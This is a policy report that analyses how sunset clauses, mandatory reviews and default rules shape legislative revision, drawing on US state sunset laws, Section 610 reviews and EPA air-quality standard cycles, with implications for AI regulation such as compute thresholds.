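**Lobbying.** Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, and James Madison objected that each expiry would bring more lobbying and faction. Kysar makes a modern version of this objection, arguing that a legislator can threaten to do nothing and let a law lapse, and can collect campaign contributions from those who need it renewed. The US tax code had 44 expiring provisions before a 2002 law tightened the limits on campaign finance, and more than 200 afterwards. Kysar argues that limits on contributions in any one period encourage legislators to spread their favors over time. Lobbyists also gain. One said in 1995 that the trick was to promise clients a fight for permanent extension, warn them that it was a long shot, and come back with one more year.

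Gersen argues that interest groups pay less for a benefit that may end. Suppose a law is worth 1 a year to an industry, which values each year's benefit at 0.9 of the previous year's. A permanent law is then worth 10 today, and a three-year law is worth 2.71. If Congress renews the three-year law forever, the industry's payments are also worth 10 today. Cheaper laws may also attract smaller groups that couldn't have afforded a permanent one, so total lobbying could rise or fall. Repeated dealings might make lobbyists more honest, since legislators can punish those who misled them last time, but Kysar thinks they are just as likely to produce capture.

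I find it hard to settle this in theory, but the objection is clearly strongest against laws that lapse.

If a rule continues by default, a legislator who wants to threaten an industry has to push a repeal through the whole legislature. A self-executing rule gives legislators even fewer favors to trade for support, because it changes without a vote. For example, before 1981, inflation pushed American taxpayers into higher brackets, and Congress responded with tax cuts that it could steer to favored groups. Indexing the brackets to inflation removed that opportunity.

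Firms invest less when they can't tell what the rules will be. A safety system that costs 10 and saves a developer 4 a year in fines pays for itself only if the rule lasts at least three years. Firms' expectations can therefore matter as much as what the legislature does, a point that *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015) also raises. Gersen adds that the legislature may misjudge how well a temporary rule works. Firms rush to use a temporary tax break and put off complying with a temporary burden, so the tax break looks more effective than it is and the burden looks less effective than it is.

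Permanent laws are also uncertain, because any later majority can repeal them. Participants at the conference that IRGC reports on therefore favored planning revisions in advance, so that firms at least know when a rule may change and on what grounds. This answer works well for a review with a fixed date and published criteria, but poorly for a clause like Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, under which the Commission acts "when necessary". Gersen's worry about false lessons is also weaker where the evidence comes from outside research, such as tests of what AI models can do, rather than from how firms respond to the law.

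**Broken commitments.** A legislature can cancel any promise it has made to itself. In 1985, Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which ordered automatic spending cuts whenever the deficit exceeded a yearly target. Lawmakers moved the targets and used accounting tricks, then abandoned the scheme after a recession began in 1990 and the required cuts became very large. In 2011, Congress threatened $1.2 trillion in cuts to force a deal on the deficit, but the threat was too mild to produce one, and the cuts took effect in 2013. Kysar concludes that choosing the right size of penalty in advance is nearly impossible.

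But cancelling a commitment also takes a majority, and the commitment's supporters can try to block the cancellation. Whether the commitment survives depends on who those supporters are and what happens by default.

### What each default leads to

Suppose two chambers and a governor must all agree to change an AI law, whose strictness can range from 0 (no rule) to 10. One chamber's ideal is 2, the other's is 5, and the governor's is 7. Each prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal. The law is currently at 4.

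If the default is to continue, the rule stays at 4. The first chamber blocks anything stricter, and the other two block anything looser.

If the rule lapses to 0, all three would rather have a rule of 2 than none, so they have reason to agree on a new one. But the first chamber is no better off with 4 than with 0, so it can hold out for a rule below 4. The new rule ends up between 2 and 4.

If the rule tightens automatically to 6, it stays there, because the governor blocks any loosening. If it tightens to 9, even the governor finds it too strict, and all three agree to lower it to between 5 and 7.

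| Default | Result if they strike a deal whenever all would gain | Result if no deal gets done |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lapse to 0 | Between 2 and 4 | 0 |
| Tighten to 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tighten to 9 | Between 5 and 7 | 9 |

The same people with the same views end up with quite different laws depending on whether a rule tightens automatically or lapses. An automatic tightening survives if at least one of those who can block its repeal wants to keep it, so a moderate step is more likely to survive than a drastic one. A lapse favors whoever wants the weakest rule. It can also produce a result that nobody wants if the legislature is too busy or too divided to pass a replacement.

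Under all nine AI clauses in force, the existing rule continues by default, so a review can change the law only by persuading whoever is blocking the change. If a report persuaded the first chamber to want 5 instead of 2, the rule would move from 4 to 5. A report that persuaded only the governor would have no effect. The EU's delegated acts are a partial exception, because once the Commission has adopted one, it takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

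Policy drift can break such a deadlock, but only slowly. Suppose better algorithms weaken a fixed compute threshold, so that its effective strictness slides from 4 towards 0. The law stays unchanged until its strictness falls below 2, when all three actors agree that it is too weak. The law stays out of date for longer when the actors disagree more.

A formula could correct for drift, but an imperfect one may remove the pressure for a proper revision. In Kysar's example, the top tax rate is 25 per cent, both houses of Congress want 35 and the president wants 40. Without a formula, the gap might be large enough to make Congress act. If a formula raises the rate to 34, Congress may not act to add the last percentage point. Kysar considers this a narrow problem, since it arises only when the formula's result falls just short of what Congress wants, and 34 is still much closer to that than 25.

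### What only data can settle

The theory gives a break-even value for q but doesn't predict its actual value. Gersen had no comprehensive study to draw on in 2007, and found only that Congress sometimes renews expiring laws with little thought, sometimes rewrites them and sometimes lets them lapse. The theory also can't determine whether more frequent reviews increase total lobbying, or whether firms actually hold back investment when a review is due.

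The argument about defaults is easier to test. It implies that similar rules should have different outcomes depending on what happens when nobody acts, and that rules which continue by default should seldom change, even after a critical review. But legislators choose the default, which complicates the test. They may attach sunset clauses to laws they already doubt, and those laws would end more often even if the clause had no effect.

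## How often sunset clauses and ordered reviews change the rules

Most of the evidence on laws that lapse by default comes from the American states. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, setting dates on which state agencies would close unless the legislature voted to keep them. By 1982, 36 states had adopted sunset laws, according to Kearney's *Sunset* (1990), a survey of the adopters. Congress had already tried the device on a small scale in a 1972 act under which advisory committees end after two years unless renewed. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* suggests this was perhaps the first federal example.

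These laws mostly set expiry dates for agencies rather than rules. A board that licenses barbers has little in common with a compute threshold, so the figures below can't be used to forecast what will happen in AI law. But they show what legislatures tend to do when a deadline forces them to look at something they would otherwise have left alone.

### Agencies with an expiry date

Texas has one of the longest records of sunset reviews. As an agency's expiration date approaches, it writes a self-evaluation. The staff of the state's Sunset Advisory Commission then study the agency and publish recommendations. The commission's 12 members, 10 of them legislators, hold a hearing and vote on what to propose. If the legislature passes a bill to continue the agency, the agency typically gets another 12 years. Otherwise it closes, with up to a year to wind up its business. The commission's *Sunset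 in Texas* (2025) lists 134 bodies on the schedule, though a few, such as river authorities, are reviewed but not subject to abolition.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. After them, the legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7 per cent of the reviews) and abolished another 54 but moved or merged their work (9 per cent). *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (Mulverhill, 2017) gives totals of 38 and 46 as of 2017, so the following eight years added four outright abolitions and eight in which the work was moved or merged.

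Smaller changes are much more common. Since 2001, about 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law, and in 2025 76 per cent did. These figures don't show how often a review leads to changes, because one review can produce dozens of recommendations and the commission doesn't report how many agencies came through unchanged. They also make the reviews look more effective than they are, because ten legislators sit on the commission and are unlikely to put much effort into proposals their colleagues would reject.

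An agency can be abolished while its work continues. In 2025 the Texas legislature ended the state's Lottery Commission by declining to pass a bill to continue it, but moved the lottery to another department. Sunset reviews can also leave old rules in place for decades. When the Sunset Advisory Commission examined Texas's alcohol laws in 2018–19, some forty years after the sunset process began, they were largely unchanged since 1935. That review cut the number of licences and permits from 75 to 36.

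For the other states, the best early count comes from Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted sunset laws and so had a stake in the answer. All 35 states that then had sunset laws returned its questionnaire, reported in *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982). They had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies. Where the outcome was known, legislatures had ended almost one agency in five, modified one in three and renewed the rest with little or no change. The modified share rises to almost half if one state, which had renewed a very large number of agencies unchanged, is left out.

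Some terminations changed little because the agencies had already stopped functioning. Of the sixteen agencies Mississippi scheduled for review in 1980, the legislature found only one still functioning. Some votes also took place without a real review. In 1977 the Alabama House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours. Alabama's clause had a firing rate close to 100 per cent under this report's definition, but hardly anyone can have learned anything from the process.

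The share of agencies terminated fell from 25 per cent in 1977 to 17 per cent in 1981. Later totals point to a sharper decline. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* reports 271 terminations in the first six years and about 325 by January 1989, or only about 54 in the next seven years. The comparison is rough because the two totals come from different surveys and several states had dropped their laws in the meantime. One possible explanation for the decline is that the first round of reviews eliminated the agencies that nobody would defend.

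*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collected more recent results from 11 states, mostly between 2005 and 2014. Legislatures there ended 104 of the 505 boards and laws they reviewed, or 21 per cent. Ohio accounts for 79 of the 104, because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share is 11 per cent. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware together reviewed 48 bodies and ended none.

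Baugus and Bose also read 15 sunset reports to look for outcomes other than termination. Five ended in renewal without significant changes, seven in renewal with significant changes or recommendations, two in abolition and one in a deferred decision. They call this sample unscientific, but in it, as in the 1982 survey and the Texas figures, legislatures altered an expiring body far more often than they ended it.

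### Sunset laws that states dropped

Many states gave up on sunset reviews. Daniels, drawing on Kearney's survey, lists 12 of the 36 states that adopted sunset laws as having repealed or suspended them. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) describes a 2001 survey in which 32 of the 45 responding states had tried a sunset process and half of those had dropped it. Some states later resumed reviews, including Nevada and Delaware, which are on Daniels's list but were reviewing agencies under comprehensive sunset laws in 2010.

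Illinois had ended 50 agencies and Arkansas 28, so a lack of terminations doesn't explain the repeals. Kearney found that the states that abandoned sunset reviews, except Illinois, tended to have weak legislatures, whose part-time members and small staffs struggled to finish the reviews. The median review in the 1982 survey took 500 hours of staff time. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than the state gained from eliminating programmes.

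Other states kept the reviews but changed what happened if the legislature did nothing, from expiry to continuation. One state ended automatic expiry in 1992, according to a note to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, and its legislature now has to pass a bill to close an agency. North Carolina had removed automatic termination in 1981.

It is harder to say whether sunset laws made government cheaper or better. The Texas commission claims a return of $17 for every dollar spent on it. Baugus and Bose cite a Nevada study that estimated $27 for Texas over an earlier period, and $42 for Minnesota. But they also cite a 2009 dissertation in which Jonathan Waller found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. Both results could be true if the states that adopted sunset laws had been more wasteful than the rest and then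 cut their spending to a similar level.

A recent study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt reports a much larger effect. It compares states that adopted sunset laws at different times between 1963 and 2022, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt writes that adoption was associated with a rise of about 27 per cent in economic output per person within ten years.

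An effect of that size is very hard to believe. It would mean that reviewing agencies, most of which survived, made a state more than a quarter richer. Quandt acknowledges that the estimate is meaningfully smaller without poorly matched states, and that some groups of adopters show negative effects. Quandt also works at the Cicero Institute, which promotes the findings. The timing of the effect is more credible than its size. The gains taper off after about five years, and the termination counts fall in much the same way. Quandt attributes the tapering gains to early reviews clearing a backlog and agencies then learning how to survive.

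### Expiring laws in Congress

Congress has used expiry dates more selectively, often to settle disputes over laws it was unsure about. The deadlines in three well-known cases had very different outcomes.

The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent. It set new expiry dates for the other two, which covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to another, and then postponed those dates several times, once by only two months.

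In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using the business-records provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the provision next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then replaced it with a version that ended bulk collection. The expiry date mattered because opponents of the programme could refuse to renew it. But earlier expiry dates, which passed before the public knew what the government was doing, had not produced that change.

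Both provisions lapsed again in March 2020. The House and Senate each passed a renewal that spring, but they had not agreed on a single text when President Trump threatened a veto. So the powers ended even though majorities in both chambers had voted to keep them in some form. The same result was possible in the previous section's example, where three actors all preferred some rule to none.

In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted to extend the ban by amending another bill, but that bill failed, and the ban expired in September. A 2004 evaluation by the criminologist Christopher Koper, funded by the Justice Department, concluded that renewing the ban would probably have a small effect on gun violence at best. Opponents could let the ban end just by preventing a vote, without having to win an argument about this evidence.

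Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. Congress enacted it in 2008, extended it unchanged in 2012, and added some limits in 2018. In 2024 Congress restricted the FBI's searches for information about Americans, widened the range of companies that must cooperate, and set the next expiry for April 2026. That renewal made the law stricter in one respect and broader in another, so counting it as one revision does little to show whether the law was tightened or loosened. The threat of a lapse is also weaker than it appears, because surveillance that the special court has already approved can continue until the approval runs out, which may be up to a year later.

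### When an agency can renew its own rule

An expiry date puts less pressure on an agency that can extend the rule by itself. Under Australia's Legislation Act 2003, most regulations and similar instruments lapse about ten years after registration. The responsible minister can make a replacement without Parliament's approval, although Parliament may disallow it, and the Attorney-General can postpone an expiry by up to two years. This avoids the accidental lapses that have happened in Congress, but it also lets a minister reissue an old rule with little outside scrutiny.

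In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14270 applied a similar method to American energy rules. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) explains that agencies had to set conditional expiry dates, one year ahead for existing rules and no more than five years ahead for new ones. An agency can extend a rule repeatedly, by up to five years each time, after taking public comments on the rule's costs and benefits.

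Jones Day compares the order to the Texas process, but Texas agencies can't renew themselves. The order also exempts rules labelled "deregulatory", according to Resources' *If/Then*, so if an agency fails to act, only the rules that impose burdens expire. A similar clause in an AI law would loosen the law by default, regardless of how the models' capabilities had changed.

### Reviews that nobody carries out

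A law that orders a review but sets no expiry date won't lapse by accident. However, officials can ignore the order, and the rule then stays in force unchanged.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, tried to find out how often American agencies had updated old rules in light of better knowledge. Of the reviews that presidents from Carter to Clinton ordered, only George H. W. Bush's 90-day review in 1992 left a public account of its results. Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who advised on that review, still had difficulty identifying specific changes that followed from it.

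McCray and colleagues started with a summary of the 1992 agency reports. The summary covered nearly 40 agencies but yielded only 11 usable cases. They found 12 more by asking lawyers and officials, and added nine government-wide initiatives, for a total of 32. Nineteen of the 32 concerned a particular agency's environmental, health or safety rules, and four concerned defence or financial agencies.

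McCray and colleagues then checked whether each initiative had happened and whether it had involved substantive changes to rules rather than minor changes in paperwork. More than half did not meet both conditions. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. The Federal Aviation Administration had planned to ask the public regularly for its "worst three" rules, but the researchers found no sign that it had.

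The second test was for what McCray and colleagues call "planned adaptation", which, like IRGC's planned adaptive regulation, requires both a commitment to re-evaluate and new evidence. In a few cases, officials changed or removed rules without seriously trying to find out what the rules had done, which McCray and colleagues call changing without learning. An AI agency would do the same if it raised a compute threshold because the yearly review was due, without testing any models near the threshold.

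In several other cases, regulators learned how their rules had worked but did not change them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, had an active programme that measured the effects of its past safety rules and published a series of reports. Its staff told McCray and colleagues that they knew of no case in which the agency had used the reports to adjust the rules. A revision clause that requires only an annual report, like those in New York and Illinois, could easily lead to the same result.

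Five of the 32 initiatives, or 16 per cent, passed both tests. These five cover air pollution standards, the safety of medicines, aircraft safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

Aircraft safety is the closest of these to a capability trigger, because an event starts the inquiry. When a civil aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends an on-call team of investigators. The board cannot change the rules, but it has made well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80 per cent of them. Congress made the board independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's proposed remedies.

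The two nutrition programmes are less secure. Panels of scientists at the National Academies, which advise the government but are not part of it, revise the recommended amounts of vitamins and other nutrients. They used to do this about every five years. Since the National Institutes of Health withdrew its core funding in 1995, reviews of human nutrition have depended on finding sponsors for each one, and nine government agencies had to fund a 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium. A review can therefore stop working without anyone repealing the clause.

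All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. The pressure to create a programme generally came from outside the agency, often from Congress, in the cases where McCray and colleagues traced its origin. Agencies have reasons to resist such programmes besides the fear of looking arbitrary. Firms may not take a rule seriously if it could soon change, and some officials said their budgets for writing new rules were already stretched.

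They also point out that nobody has a reason to pay for research on whether a permanent rule works. A scheduled review creates one, because researchers and their funders know that somebody will need the results by a certain date. California's AI clause schedules reviews and separates the body that recommends from the body that decides, but its five criteria don't require the state to commission new research.

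McCray and colleagues call their survey of 32 cases preliminary and their search informal. Each case is a programme rather than an individual review, so an initiative covering every federal agency counts the same as one covering a single set of standards. An initiative they could not confirm may also still have taken place. For instance, they report that the White House budget office had evidently abandoned, by 2004, a scheme for the public to nominate outdated rules, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules*, dated 2008, describes the office as still collecting nominations. The share of initiatives that never took place may therefore be somewhat smaller than the survey suggests.

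### Section 610

Federal agencies have found ways to avoid the reviews required by the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980. Section 610 of the act requires every agency to review any rule that has a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities" (small businesses, local governments and other organizations) within ten years of publication, then decide whether to keep, amend or rescind it. Each year, the agency must also announce which rules it will review in the next twelve months.

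The Congressional Research Service used these announcements to estimate how many reviews agencies were conducting. In June 2004, agencies listed 416 planned rules that would affect small entities in this way, and 35 upcoming section 610 reviews. In December they listed 408 rules and 31 reviews, but 27 of those reviews had already appeared in June. The Department of Commerce, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Small Business Administration listed no reviews in either month. The Service concluded that agencies appeared to be reviewing fewer than 10 per cent of the rules that affect small entities.

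That figure is approximate because the rules on the list were new, while the reviews due in 2004 concerned rules from around 1994, and nobody had recorded how many of those there were. Announcing a review also doesn't guarantee that it will be completed. *Regulatory Reform*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 34 review notices from October 1997 and found that 31 didn't meet the Act's requirements. Fifteen of those concerned rules that, according to the notices themselves, had no significant effect on small entities.

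More recent figures for one agency are similar. According to the American Action Forum's *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has listed 388 completed actions affecting small entities since 1998, but has reviewed, or begun to review, only 46 rules since 1997. That is about 12 per cent. The share of due rules that were reviewed is probably higher, since some of the 388 were less than ten years old and not yet due.

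When agencies did not conduct a review, it was usually because they had decided that the condition for one had not been met. They rarely refused outright. Congress never defined "significant" or "substantial" in the Regulatory Flexibility Act, and left each agency to judge its own rules. The EPA once decided that a rule costing more than 5,000 small businesses over $5,000 each did not meet the condition. In the two and a half years after Congress tried to strengthen the Act in 1996, the EPA certified that 96 per cent of its proposed rules would have no significant impact, up nearly 20 percentage points.

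Other agencies avoided the review in different ways. Some argued that the burden came from the underlying statute rather than their rule. Some asked whether amending a rule restarted the ten-year clock, which would let an agency postpone the review forever by making a small amendment every nine years. The Small Business Administration, whose advocacy office monitors compliance with the Act, said it had reviewed all its rules in the 1990s under a presidential initiative, but GAO found that those reviews did not meet the requirements.

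The Department of Transportation adopted a stricter reading. It took the word "have" in the statute to mean that it must check the present effect of every rule, whatever it had originally predicted, and it has reviewed all its rules on a rolling schedule. Every agency was subject to the same clause, so the difference came from how officials chose to read it.

Agencies face little pressure to read section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act strictly. The Act has no penalty for skipping a review. Small businesses have been able to sue over section 610 since 1996, but the American Action Forum, which favors more such reviews, searched for such cases and found none.

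Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act has the same gap, because the Commission decides when its own duty arises. Section 610 at least has a ten-year limit, which Article 51(3) lacks.

### Reviews in Britain and the European Union

Under a 2015 Act, British ministers who make regulations affecting business generally have to include a clause requiring a review within five years, or explain why one would be inappropriate. The clause makes clear which regulations need a review and by when. But a regulation stays in force even if its review is late, so a department with other priorities can postpone the review.

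A 2018 special report by the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission managed its reviews of existing legislation fairly well, but that the review clauses were often unclear about what the Commission had to produce and by when. Unclear clauses make it hard to establish even how often the required reviews happen. If a law requires a "report" and the Commission publishes four pages describing how member states have applied the law, one reader may count the review as done and another as missed.

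### Do reviews lead to changes?

The section 610 figures give the number of reviews but not their results. The best American evidence on results is GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), which looked at nine agencies that had completed more than 1,300 reviews between 2001 and 2006. A law or order required some of these reviews, and the agencies chose to do the others. The required reviews most often led to no change. Agencies told GAO that their voluntary reviews led to action more often, a point GAO repeated in later testimony, *Federal Rulemaking*.

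Mandatory reviews can be useful even if they change a smaller share of rules than voluntary ones do. An agency usually starts a voluntary review because it already suspects that something is wrong, whereas a mandatory review covers good rules as well as bad ones. Suppose 60 per cent of the rules that agencies pick need changing, compared with 15 per cent of the rules due for mandatory review. Equally careful reviewers would then report very different revision rates.

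The same caution applies to reviews under President Obama, who in 2011 ordered agencies to plan reviews of their existing rules but let them choose which rules to review. GAO's second *Reexamining Regulations*, from 2014, found that almost all the completed analyses had led agencies to change regulations or take other action. But the economist Joseph Aldy called the record mixed in an assessment summarized by Wiener and Ribeiro. Agencies had reviewed several hundred rules, but very few of their new rules were revisions based on such a review, and very few included plans for their own future review.

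The table puts the main counts together.

| Dataset | Denominator | Firing rate | Revision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas sunset reviews, 1977–2025 | 603 reviews | Not reported | 16% abolished or merged; smaller changes not counted by agency |
| Sunset reviews in 35 states, 1976–81 | Nearly 1,500 agencies | Not reported | 57% ended or modified in 1981, where the outcome is known |
| Sunset reviews in 11 states, 2005–14 | 505 reviews | Not reported | 21% ended, or 11% without Ohio; modifications not counted |
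| Federal review initiatives | 32 initiatives | Under half confirmed as real and substantive | 16% of all 32 both gathered evidence and revised rules |
| Section 610, all agencies, 2004 | About 410 planned rules | Under 10% | Not reported |
| Section 610, EPA, since 1997 | 388 completed actions | About 12% | Not reported |
| Reviews at nine federal agencies, 2001–06 | Over 1,300 completed reviews | Not reported | No change was the most common result of mandatory reviews |

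No row gives separate figures for both rates. The sunset counts cover only reviews that took place, and the section 610 counts do not include outcomes. Multiplying the best figure from each side (10 per cent by 57) gives about 6 per cent, but the result would not describe any real institution, because one figure comes from federal agencies that could ignore a review and the other from state legislatures that could not.

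The pattern fits the theory's prediction that rules seldom change when they continue by default, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the default. States usually began their sunset reviews with small licensing boards that had few defenders outside the trade, while section 610 covers rules that a federal agency had recently fought to adopt. The boards might have changed more often under any default.

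### Changes that the counts miss

Some agencies improve before they are reviewed. In the 1982 survey, a third of the states reported that agencies had been "cleaning shop" ahead of a sunset review. If 100 agencies face review, 20 fix a serious fault beforehand, and the legislature then changes 15 of the others, the revision rate is 15 per cent, but the clause has improved 35 agencies. An AI developer or regulator might likewise act early to avoid an awkward review, and a count of amended thresholds would not include that change.

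Other laws passed only because they had an expiry date. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. The assault weapons ban is a plausible example, since its supporters accepted the ten-year limit as part of a compromise. The ban is a failure when measured by renewal, but if the alternative was no ban, the clause gave its supporters ten years of the law they wanted.

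Counting only the agencies that a sunset law ended can also overstate its effect. Florida ended 90 agencies under its sunset law but created 104 new ones over the same period.

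## Review cycles in environmental law

The counts above mostly cover many different agencies, each reviewed once or twice. In American environmental law, a few review clauses have come due repeatedly over decades, with EPA responsible each time, so we can estimate both a firing rate and a revision rate for each clause.

### Air quality standards

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA sets national ambient air quality standards (NAAQS), which limit how much of six common pollutants the outdoor air may contain. In 1977 Congress told EPA to complete a "thorough review" of every standard, and of the science behind it, by the end of 1980 and every five years after that, and to revise the standards where appropriate. McCray and colleagues call this probably the most fully developed programme of planned adaptation in their survey, though Congress added it as a last-minute detail while reconciling two versions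 of a bill.

A review starts with a plan that sets its scope and schedule. EPA scientists then assess the research on the pollutant's effects, and other staff work out which policy options the evidence could support. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, checks this work and recommends whether to change the standard. The head of EPA, known as the Administrator, proposes a decision, takes public comments and issues a final rule.

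The EPA Administrator can reject the committee's advice but has to explain why, according to the 2026 appeals court opinion in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (FindLaw). In 2006 the committee recommended lowering the annual limit on fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 13 or 14, but EPA left it at 15. A federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that EPA had not adequately explained this decision, and in 2013 EPA lowered the limit to 12.

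The table lists EPA's decisions since the 1977 amendments on the primary standards, which protect health. It combines EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* with its timelines for ozone, sulfur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide. The entries for the 2018 nitrogen dioxide decision and the 2016 lead decision come from *NAAQS* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block.

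| Pollutant | Tightened | Kept | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 1997, 2006, 2013, 2024 | 2020 | 1987: new measure |
| Ozone | 1997, 2008, 2015 | 1993, 2020 | 1979: loosened |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 2010 | 1985, 1996, 2018 | |
| Sulfur dioxide | 2010 | 1996, 2019 | |
| Carbon monoxide | | 1985, 1994, 2011 | |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016 | |

EPA tightened a standard ten times, left it unchanged twelve times and loosened it once. The one loosening is uncertain. In 1979 EPA raised the ozone limit from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million, but Legal Planet's *Evolving Air Quality Standards* (2023) points out that the older limit applied to all photochemical oxidants and the newer one to ozone alone. Some of the tightenings were mixed. In 2006 EPA lowered the daily limit on fine particles but abolished the annual limit on coarser ones.

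If the five-year dates in the statute apply to each pollutant, 60 reviews fell due between 1980 and 2025. EPA completed 23 of them, counting late reviews but not the 2024 decision, which it made outside the cycle. That is a firing rate of 38 per cent. Eleven of the 23 changed the standard, a revision rate of 48 per cent, so about 18 per cent of the reviews due led to a changed standard. The firing rate would be higher if the five years ran from the previous review, because a late review would then postpone all the later ones.

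Most of the reviews were late. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) found that EPA had reviewed only one standard by the 1980 deadline and finished two others four years late. The median gap between completed reviews of the same pollutant is about nine years. EPA has also been late with its other duties under the Clean Air Act. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, examined more than 1,000 deadlines in *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* and found that the agency had missed 84 per cent of them, by an average of 4.3 years.

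McCray and colleagues suggest that reviews every five years may be more frequent than policy requires, given how slowly the science moves. Before later reviews of the particle standard, Congress gave EPA more research money than it had requested, and a ten-year programme studied the questions those reviews would have to answer. The research changed what EPA measured as well as how much it allowed. The original standard covered all airborne particles, but studies showed that the smaller ones did most of the harm, so EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres across in 1987 and added a limit for those under 2.5 in 1997. If computation stops being a good guide to danger, an AI law may also need to measure something else, and a review that can only raise or lower the threshold would not allow that.

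### Lawsuits over missed deadlines

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue EPA for failing to perform a mandatory duty, and such suits have led to many reviews. EPA issued its decision on carbon monoxide on a schedule set by a court (EPA, 2011). The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality* attributes the 2013 particle standard partly to a court order and a consent agreement. After EPA missed a 2015 deadline on nitrogen dioxide, the Center for Biological Diversity and others sued, and EPA had to commit to a decision date, according to Lion Technology's *EPA Proposes Keeping Current NAAQS for Nitrogen Dioxide*.

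A court can order EPA to finish a review but can't tell it what to conclude. The carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide reviews both left their standards unchanged.

The lawsuits have now stopped. In April 2026, Jenner & Block listed the reviews of ozone, sulfur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide, lead and carbon monoxide as overdue, with the carbon monoxide review about a decade late. Nobody had sued over any of the five. According to Jenner & Block, environmental groups don't want the current administration to carry out the reviews because they expect to dislike the results. A deadline that depends on private lawsuits therefore has force only when somebody with the means to sue expects to gain from the review. Industry could sue too, but a company that is content with the present limit has little reason to.

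The groups' caution has some basis in the record. Under President George W. Bush, EPA completed three reviews and tightened the standard each time. Under President Obama, it completed six and tightened the standard in four. In President Trump's first term, it completed four and changed none of the standards. One of the four was an ozone review, which EPA (2020) said was only the second ever finished within five years. The numbers are small, and the four standards that EPA kept under Trump had all been tightened in 2010 or later, so there may have been less reason to change them.

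The order of the steps also depends partly on who is in office. Administrator Lisa Jackson reinstated the staff's policy assessment in 2009, after the previous administration had dropped it (EPA, *Historical Information on the NAAQS Review Process*). In 2018 EPA announced a faster process and disbanded a panel of specialists that had advised on a single pollutant (Congressional Research Service, *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards*).

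### The fine-particle standard since 2020

In December 2020 EPA kept the annual limit on fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. Some members of its advisory committee thought the link between fine particles and early death was still too uncertain to justify a lower limit, while others pointed to studies that found harm in places where the air already met the standard. The Administrator sided with the first group and noted that the average concentration across the main studies was 13.5 micrograms, above the existing limit.

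EPA reopened the decision six months later, under President Biden. It published a supplement covering newer studies, and this time every committee member agreed that 12 was too high. Most recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11. EPA chose 9 and issued the rule in early 2024. The newer studies may explain the different conclusion, but so may the change in membership. The new Administrator had dismissed the old committee in 2021 and appointed another.

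Industry groups and several states challenged the rule in court. EPA defended it at first, but in November 2025, under President Trump, it asked the court to strike the rule down. A ruling in EPA's favor would have spared the agency from repealing the rule through the usual procedure, with a published proposal and public comments (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). The limit would have gone back to 12 without a new review of the science.

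The court refused on 26 June 2026. EPA had argued that it could not change a standard between five-year reviews without first doing a "thorough review". The judges held that the requirement applies only to the scheduled reviews, because otherwise EPA couldn't respond promptly to new science. An administration that wants a weaker standard can also change it between reviews. Brittany Pemberton, a lawyer quoted by Bracewell (2026), thinks the decision makes it easier for the current EPA to reconsider the rule, although any new limit would still have to protect health with an adequate margin of safety.

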